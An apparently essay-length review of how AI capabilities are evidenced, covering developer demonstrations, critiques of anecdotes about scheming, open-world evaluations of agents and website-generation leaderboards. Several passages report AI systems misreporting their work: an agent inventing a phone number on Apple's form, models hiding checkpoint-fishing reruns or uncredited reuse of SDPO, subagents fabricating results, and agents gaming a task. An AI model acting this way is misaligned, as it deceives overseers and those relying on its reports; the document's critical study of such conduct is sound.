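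Anthropic adds that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8. This suggests better play, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of games, and Anthropic gives neither that number nor the rates. Suppose Fable 5 reached the final act in three of 20 games and Opus 4.8 in one of 20. If those four successes were distributed at random among the 40 games, Fable 5 would have at least three of them about 30% of the time. With 30 successes in 200 games against 10 in 200, a ratio at least as high would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

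### Three results in biology

Anthropic's own protein designers reported the tenfold speed-up in drug design, which applies to "aspects" of the process. If those aspects normally take up a fifth of a project, making them ten times faster shortens the whole project by 18%. Anthropic does not say how the designers measured the speed-up.

Anthropic gives more detail about one study, in which Mythos 5 had protein-design software and no human help. The model chose where on each target protein a drug should bind, ran the design tools and recovered when something went wrong. Nine of the 14 targets yielded what Anthropic calls strong candidates. If the targets were a random sample of some larger class, the true rate for that class could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 84%, but Anthropic does not say how it picked them. It also does not say what made a candidate strong, so readers can't tell whether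 the judgment was based on computer predictions or laboratory tests. Anthropic says the model matched or beat skilled human operators, but does not say how many operators there were or how they scored.

The comparison of hypotheses has the best design of the six. Anthropic's scientists read molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and from Opus-class models without knowing which was which, and preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time. Blinding matters here because the judges work for the company that made the model, but it may not fully work because people who use these models every day may recognise their styles.

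The number of comparisons is again missing. Eight preferences out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 49%, which is essentially no preference, while 80 out of 100 would put the rate above 70%. Even a firm 80% would show only that experts prefer the new model's ideas to the old model's. Both sets could be worse than a good graduate student's, and an attractive hypothesis may be false. Anthropic has advanced several of the hypotheses to experiments, and a laboratory working independently on the same problem has published a study supporting one of them, about how a protein in the bacterium *E. coli* works. This is a real success, but its weight as evidence depends on how many hypotheses the model had produced.

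Anthropic says Mythos 5 is its first model to consistently produce novel and compelling hypotheses. The system card, published the same day, lists "weak open-ended ideation" among the reasons Anthropic judged that the model falls short of the company's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons. In tests for that risk, the model reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered novel.

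Both statements may be true, because the tasks were different, and a model's ideas can be better than its predecessors' and still seldom be new. But Anthropic stood to benefit from both. A launch post is meant to attract customers, and a finding that the model lacks originality helps justify releasing it. A reader who saw only one of the two documents would get the wrong impression.

In genomics, Mythos 5 worked for over a week with only high-level human input. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a small machine-learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic says that this model outperformed a model 100 times its size that was recently published in *Science*. The comparison covers the small model's performance at one task, and Anthropic does not name the measure used. As evidence about Mythos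 5 itself, the project is a single success at a long piece of research. At launch, Anthropic intended to publish the results within months, which would let other scientists run both models on the same data.

### Sparks, and two demonstrations that fell apart

The best-known collection of such demonstrations is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. They had early access to GPT-4, made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor. Because GPT-4's training data might have included benchmark questions, they invented unusual tasks. In one, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing was crude but recognisable. To check that GPT-4 had not copied an existing drawing, they removed the horn from the code and asked it to put the horn back, which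 it did in the right place.

Bubeck and colleagues called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal" and accepted that it might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation, but defended it as a necessary first step. They also reported failures, including mistakes in simple arithmetic. Critics cited the admission about rigor. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. Outsiders also could not repeat the trials, because the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released was not the one Microsoft had tested.

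The claims in *Sparks* that GPT-4 could do particular things have held up, and nobody now doubts that a language model can draw with code. The title's suggestion that GPT-4 was an early form of general intelligence was the weak part, because surprising examples could not settle the question while people disagreed about what that would mean.

Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model appeared to show Gemini watching a person's hands and chatting aloud about what it saw. After questions from Bloomberg, Google confirmed that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors unprompted, but Google had shown it pictures of the three gestures together and asked what the person was doing, with a hint that it was a game. Gemini did identify the game, though under much easier conditions than viewers saw. Google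 had noted under the video that it had shortened the outputs and reduced the delays, and it described the real prompts in a separate blog post.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had shown skill at searching the literature, which was useful because the solutions were correct and some were in obscure papers.

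When a demonstration is discredited, it removes one piece of evidence for an ability but provides hardly any evidence against it. Soon after this one, AI did solve open problems, including famous ones, and in November 2026 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

### Lessons from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers rely too much on striking examples when they study scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

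Attempts to teach apes sign language seemed successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers raised her almost as a child and badly wanted her to succeed. Researchers in the field recorded the most impressive moments without calculating how often such combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared their hopes, but he recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. When he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

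Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in an often-repeated story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 could not. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders do not know what other hints GPT-4 received. In another study, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess by hacking the game, but their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

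Some of this criticism applies less to capabilities than to scheming. A claim about scheming is partly about what a model tends to do, and one episode is poor evidence of a tendency. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. She may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern would show which. A single episode can be enough to show a capability, as one good serve shows that she can hit one.

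Cueing is just as much a problem here, because a success counts only if the model achieved it itself. Google's hint that the gestures were a game closely resembles the trainers' cues to Nim. A harness that reads the map for a model playing Pokémon, or a scientist who steers a model away from dead ends, can have the same effect less visibly. Terrace's remedy of keeping and publishing the whole record also applies. qingze could discover what Fable 5 had memorised only by reading all the logs, and Anthropic's time-lapse video would not have shown it.

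Anecdotes have the advantage of being available early, whereas a proper test may take months, and models change faster than that. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with chimpanzees does not hold here, because chimpanzees were not getting better at language every few months. They accept that a quick, rough report is sometimes justified, and that anecdotes are useful for drawing attention to risks and worst cases. They ask that researchers also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, which would have added a sentence to many of the demonstrations above.

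Anecdotes also give researchers ideas for tests. A single odd line about Oak's Parcel in a long log led within weeks to a trial on an unfamiliar game and a plan for a better one. The unicorn drawing led Bubeck and colleagues to the test with the missing horn. In both cases, someone followed up a surprising result by changing one thing to see what would happen.

### An outside check on Mythos

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claim by collecting everything that is public. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, and it limited access to selected organisations. Many people suspected hype. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not test the model and that it was unclear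 what part people had played in its successes.

Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It began by separating the two abilities that Anthropic had put together, because the evidence for them was very different.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks relevant to exploiting known weaknesses into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from outside testers, so the finding does not rely only on Anthropic's own results. One of these testers, the AI Security Institute, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier models and improved significantly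 on simulated attacks with many stages.

Epoch AI could also explain why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

No public benchmark could still separate the best models at finding weaknesses in source code, so Epoch AI turned to indirect evidence. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may partly reflect spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to organisations that would look for weaknesses with its new model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them too. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise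 several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more weakness, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. But code that has been searched so thoroughly has few weaknesses left to find, so it is a poor test of differences between models.

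Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at exploiting weaknesses. It considered the model's advantage in finding them uncertain, and thought it probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses were serious. Determining how much of the rise in discoveries was due to the model would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

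## Long case studies on real tasks

Most of the demonstrations above came without a record of how many attempts they took, how much people helped or what went wrong. Researchers can get much of this information by giving an agent one long, realistic job and reading its logs. Kapoor and colleagues call such a case study an open-world evaluation. They surveyed ten that various groups ran between February 2025 and March 2026. In one, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office, and in another, hundreds of agents spent a week writing a web browser.

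### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to tell these evaluations from benchmarks, which amount to five questions:

- Does the agent work in a real setting, with live users or services?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another?
- Are there few enough tasks for someone to examine each run closely?
- May people step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
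- Does the verdict rest mainly on reading the logs, and not on an average score?

No single criterion decides whether a test counts as an open-world evaluation. An early run of Claude on Pokémon Red qualifies, even though it took place in a sandbox (a computer environment closed off from the outside world), because it was one long task that people judged by watching what the agent did. GDPval, OpenAI's set of long professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work and an ordinary benchmark when another model does.

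The aim is to find the upper bound of an agent's ability, meaning what it can do with a large budget and in favourable conditions. Kapoor and colleagues care about it because an ability that is expensive and needs some help today may soon be cheap and common, and companies and governments could use the time in between to prepare.

This is also why they let people clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, which is practical in one run but not in hundreds. The hard part is deciding which obstacles are incidental, which depends on the use. A developer with one app will not mind approving a login, but a spammer submitting thousands of apps would have to approve thousands of logins.

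### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, CRUX #1, they asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They wanted a simple app because they were more interested in the paperwork than the code. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers.

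The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness for long-running work. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in usage fees. The team did two dry runs, which stopped before contact with Apple's reviewers.

In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, including $25 for development and submission. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the harness to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to subagents (helper agents it starts itself) and to keep shorter notes. This cut the running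 cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

People stepped in five times. As Kapoor and colleagues explain in the essay version of their paper, four of these interventions involved Apple's rules or the experiment's equipment. Someone had to log in to the developer account, and to approve two-factor authentication because Apple stops software from clicking on those dialogs. Someone also restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and the team had to approve the app's release. Only the fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find credentials it already had. When a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on without logging in.

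The agent made another mistake that nobody noticed at the time. It had asked for help with the credentials, but when Apple's form asked for a phone number, it invented one from a range reserved for fiction. The team had told the agent that this was an evaluation, partly so that it would ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs, and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. This may have encouraged it to make up the number.

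The published app works, but it has a sound switch that does nothing, and its screenshot in the App Store has visible formatting errors.

A pass-or-fail score would have hidden the invented number, the lost credentials and the agent's own cost-cutting. The agent passed by the team's main criterion, which was that the app be in the store at the end. Under a rule that allowed no help, it would have failed at an Apple login dialog, although it could do almost everything else. The details were also the most useful part for Apple, whose reviewers had approved an app with a false phone number and a switch that did not work. Kapoor and colleagues told the company four weeks before they published, so that it could prepare for many such submissions.

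CRUX #1 did not test whether the agent could diagnose a rejection and resubmit, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections. The app was also a breathing timer, which is about as easy to build as any app.

### One compiler, two verdicts

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, along with the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, the standard free compiler.

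It was also less efficient than GCC with optimisations switched off. Once the code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. The first complaint on the project's public page was that, without extra setup, it failed to compile "hello world", a beginner's first program.

Enthusiasts and critics of the compiler mostly agreed on the facts, but enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw a product well below what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues say the dispute arose because nobody had specified which ability the project was meant to test. The project clearly succeeded as a test of whether agents can work productively for two weeks on a precisely defined task, but was closer to a failure as a test of whether they can produce software that people would want to use and maintain. The web browser drew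 similar complaints for the same reason.

Success on a precisely defined task is also weak evidence about tasks where nobody has written down what a good result looks like. In the same month, an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild the web framework Next.js for about $1,100, and reported that the result covered 94% of the original's programming interface. But Next.js came with an extensive set of tests that the agent could work towards, and an existing tool, Vite, supplied much of the functionality.

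### Shadow evaluations of AI research

Research is often a job of that kind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not have memorised the answer or found it online. The graders had also spent months on the same question.

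Another approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference and see whether they are accepted, but peer review is erratic. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports failures too. Three of its four attempts at an AI-written paper broke down during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors.

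Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's persona can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about detecting when a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The detection method had to work without the right answers and ignore harmless changes.

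For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw for six days, including a one-day extension. It had full access to the web, credits for renting GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and $3,000 to spend on its own tokens. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewing tools, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

The authors rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personas paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

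The engineering went much better. The agents debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a "weak accept".

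Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and identified five ways the agents failed. The first was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings.

They also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the subagent never accepted a draft, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They did not backtrack when an approach failed. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the task could not be done.

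The fourth failure was a poor sense of time and money. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports spending of $1,130 in one run and $1,235 in the other. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They had acknowledged rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, but the agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

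The harness may have caused some of this. A bug in OpenClaw kept crashing the sessions, and the team's fix made the agent start again from its files and a short summary. The agent restarted this way five times in the run on personas and 14 times in the run on the alarm. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because both papers were poor. But the run with more restarts got the lower grade, and losing context could easily make an agent forget its instructions.

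Their better evidence is a rerun of the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The model failed in most of the same ways. It managed its budget just as badly but made the opposite mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final experiments and the writing. A fault specific to OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

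In November 2026 Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, reported on a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions that the original researchers had set. About 114 failed a check of research integrity, usually because the system described work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing that check, but it also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so its first place is weaker evidence than the poor results overall.

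Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has also tested research ability on a question with a numerical answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which asks a model to invent a better method of post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The method used for comparison was SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, had no internet access and had never seen the SDPO paper.

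Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding score gains that fell outside the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

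Anyone who read only the models' own reports would have credited both models with a new method. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good through luck, and their logs show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. This is the problem of the chosen example again, except that here the models chose what to report.

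Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of misrepresentation in their agents' final papers and found none. Subagents made up or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught each case. Models may be more likely to inflate their results when a task sets a target number than when they are writing a paper that can report a failure. This is only a guess, because the models were also different.

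GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its case study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent the method themselves. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, which suggests that models have difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

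Fable 5's results may understate what the underlying model can do. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their experiments because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have affected Epoch AI's test.

Questions like these also stop being useful quickly. The paper on personas came out in July 2026, so it is already of little use for testing the next generation of models.

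### How much weight one case can bear

Kapoor and colleagues concede most of the usual objections to open-world evaluations. They make six recommendations for running and reporting them:

- State which ability is under test and what would follow from a success.
- Allow help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people gave it.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Have something watch the agent during the run, such as a second agent that flags anomalies.
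- Do dry runs first.
- Report the cost along with the result.

These measures do least to address the small number of runs. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such runs cannot rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They suggest reporting success rates over many attempts where that is affordable. In this case, it was affordable for the steps before submission. Taking 20 builds to that point, at $25 each, would have cost about $500 and shown how often the agent gets that far, without adding to Apple's queue.

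Failures are harder to interpret. Two rejected papers, counted only as two failures, would be compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. The shadow evaluations are stronger evidence of a low success rate because the papers fell well short, for similar reasons, and a different model in a different harness had similar trouble. These agents are therefore unlikely to produce an acceptable paper often on such questions.

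The study does not rule out that a better harness would help a great deal. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay pointed out that keeping to a budget, remembering goals and deciding when to stop may depend on the harness as much as on the model. Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the harness after their pilot runs, but with little success. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the original authors had months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent, and that the graders complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number.

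Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the analysis, but they still can't repeat the run, because Apple's review process will change and future agents may find accounts of CRUX #1 online. Reviewers can also miss things when logs are hundreds of millions of tokens long. The team found the invented phone number only in a later round of review, so they now recommend monitoring during the run. Sometimes the logs have to stay private. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for the alarm question because the original paper was still unpublished.

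A record of interventions helps establish who deserves the credit, but it leaves room for judgement. Kapoor and colleagues admit that they could have counted the OpenClaw crash differently. Running the task both with and without help is more informative. In March 2026 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents gamed the task when left alone, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. If only the guided run had been reported, readers could easily have credited the success to the agent alone.

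Dry runs carry a similar risk because an evaluator could relabel a failed attempt as practice. The two dry runs in CRUX #1 stopped before submission, so neither was a relabeled failure. Kirgis and colleagues reported their two pilot runs and what was wrong with them.

None of the six recommendations is to use an independent judge. Apple served as one in CRUX #1, but it was not very attentive. In the shadow evaluations, co-authors of the study graded the papers. They knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say so in the paper. They recruited collaborators with other views, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to add people who disagree with them to the core team in future.

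Such bias could have made the grades too harsh, but it probably did not change the decision to reject. The agents' own reviewer, which had no stake in the debate, also rejected every draft, though usually with a "weak reject" where the experts were harsher. The reason for the failures is less certain, as some collaborators think the agents lacked creativity and others think they became locked into their first conclusions.

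## Testing website generation by trial, vote and blinded comparison

In July 2020 the developer Sharif Shameem posted a video in which he described parts of a web page in plain English, including a button that looked like a watermelon. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote the code for them. The video spread quickly because few people had expected a model trained to predict text to lay out a page. Nobody had a test for this ability. The video showed that GPT-3 could write the code for a few simple elements, but viewers could not tell how many other descriptions it had failed on, or whether it could build a page that anyone would want to publish.

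People have since tested website generation by informal trial, public vote, expert panel and automated scoring, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

### What one prompt tests

Whenever a new frontier model is released, people now run similar trials, asking it for a whole website in one prompt. Such a trial shows how well the model fills in what the prompt leaves open, such as the colours, layout and wording, and whether its code runs first time. Both are part of building a website, and the tester sees the result within minutes.

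The trial leaves out most of the work that follows a website's first draft. A bakery owner who sees the draft will want a different photograph and a shorter menu, without losing the parts she liked. A larger company usually has a site already, and a new page has to fit its existing code and payment system. Somebody also has to update the prices and fix the order form when a browser update breaks it.

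A short prompt is also easy to satisfy. In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) scored 14 models and agents on real requests for web applications, and the systems did better on vague requests than on clear ones. The researchers' explanation is that a vague request leaves a model free to do what it does well, while a clear one gives it details to get wrong. Only 78 of the 1,572 requests were vague, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that an impressive page from a one-line prompt is weak evidence that a model can follow a detailed brief.

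### How people vibe-test

An informal trial of this kind, with the user's own prompts and criteria, is called a vibe test. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, about vibe testing for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged a model's output, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. People who volunteer for such a survey probably test models more than most users do.

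Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. They used language models to pick out the individual tests, checked the results by hand and identified 18 dimensions along which the tests differed. Seven concern the input, including the type of task, its complexity, how much the prompt leaves unspecified and how tight its constraints are, and the other eleven concern the judgement, including correctness, clarity, tone, reliability and the mental effort of using the answer. Two people who test a model on "a website for a bakery" can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. One may have supplied photographs and asked for exactly three pages, while the other may care mainly about whether the code is easy to edit.

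To see how much this matters, they automated the process. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard programming exercises to suit each one. Language models judged which of two answers each user would prefer, but an answer that passed the exercise's tests always beat one that failed. As a control, they reworded the exercises without adding anything about the user. One of the pairs they compared was GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company.

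| Imaginary user | GPT-5.1's wins, original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The preferred model changed for the beginner and the intermediate learner. Itzhak and colleagues looked at the answers and found that GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its work like a tutor. GPT-5.1 became much more competitive when the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, so its poor result on the original prompts seems to have reflected its default behavior more than its capability.

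The reversal is less secure than it looks in the table. Personalising a prompt also made it longer and changed its constraints, and two of the three judges were the models being compared. Six graduate students checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the sample had only eight comparisons with personalised prompts, and those results were inconclusive. The human check therefore supports only the results on the original prompts, which were the less surprising ones. The exercises were also short coding problems. The effect could well be larger for websites, where taste matters more, but the study didn't test that.

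### Public voting

A public vote pools thousands of vibe tests. The company LMArena (now Arena) set up WebDev Arena, where a visitor asked for a website, two anonymous models each built one, and the visitor voted for the better one.

Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s. The chance that model A beats model B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two models that were never paired, provided both were paired with some of the same other models. On the usual scale, a model's score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. The chance that A beats B is then 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's score minus B's.

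A model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is 0.64. The expected share is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. The constant cancels out, so a score of 1,800 is only meaningful relative to another model's score.

The scores also don't show how often both sites were poor, because a tie between two broken sites affects the ranking in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* reports that 26% of votes were ties, and that far more of these were "both bad" verdicts than in the company's chatbot arena. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 51% of votes outright, tie 26% and lose 23%.

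At first, the arena tested something narrower than its name suggested. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces the instructions given to every model, which required a single file of TypeScript code using React, a popular library for building interfaces, and the Tailwind styling toolkit, with grey boxes for images. Willison pointed out in his blog post *WebDev Arena* that this made the arena a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind. A model that was excellent at plain HTML would have gained nothing from that skill, which is a problem of construct validity.

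Its successor, Code Arena, is closer to real development. According to InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* (2025), models there plan their work, manage files and refine an application in steps. Arena's three criteria are functionality, usability and fidelity to the request. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models in its web development section.

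A weekly digest of the rankings, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), gives these standings for 23 to 29 November 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (extra-high effort) | 1822 ±15 | 2,159 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 1820 ±11 | 5,121 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (extra-high effort) | 1773 ±9 | 6,973 |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 1764 ±8 | 9,541 |
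| 30 | MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1637 (margin not given) | not given |

The two-point gap at the top corresponds to winning 50.3% of votes, and it would take more than 100,000 direct votes between the two models to distinguish that from an even split. The 58-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra corresponds to winning 58%. Even MiMo, in thirtieth place, should beat first-placed Fable 5.2 in about one vote in four, so a user who tries each once will quite often prefer the model that the average voter likes less.

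New models' scores can change considerably. Two weeks earlier, IT之家 reported Fable 5.2's score as 1838 ±21 after 1,215 votes and called its 23-point lead over Opus 5.5 clear. The two models' margins of error combine to about 24 points, so the lead was uncertain, and it has since almost disappeared. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2026 the company also recalculated Claude Fable 5's score using only votes from 1 July onwards, but it gives no reason.

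A model's ranking also depends on its computing effort. In the mid-November standings, Sonnet 5.5 scored 1772 at extra-high effort and 1715 at high effort, a difference about the same as the gap between the leading model and GPT-6 Astra. Each entry therefore describes a model at one effort setting, and sometimes in one harness, since Arena lists some OpenAI models separately when they run in OpenAI's Codex software.

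A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies by kind of site. Arena sorted more than 250,000 prompts into seven overlapping categories and found that the rankings differed between them. In the snapshot it published, GPT-5.5 did especially well at games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark did especially well at marketing sites and consumer products. The most common category, at about 29% of prompts, was imitation of a known product or interface. The bakery owner would learn more from the ranking for brand and informational sites than from the overall ranking.

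### A panel of professionals

Arena's voters choose their own prompts, and nobody knows how carefully they look at the results. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) controlled both. In August 2025 they ran ten commercial tools, including Lovable, Replit and Figma Make, on the same 30 client briefs, producing 300 sites. They recruited 194 people with professional experience of interfaces, most of them designers, web developers or researchers.

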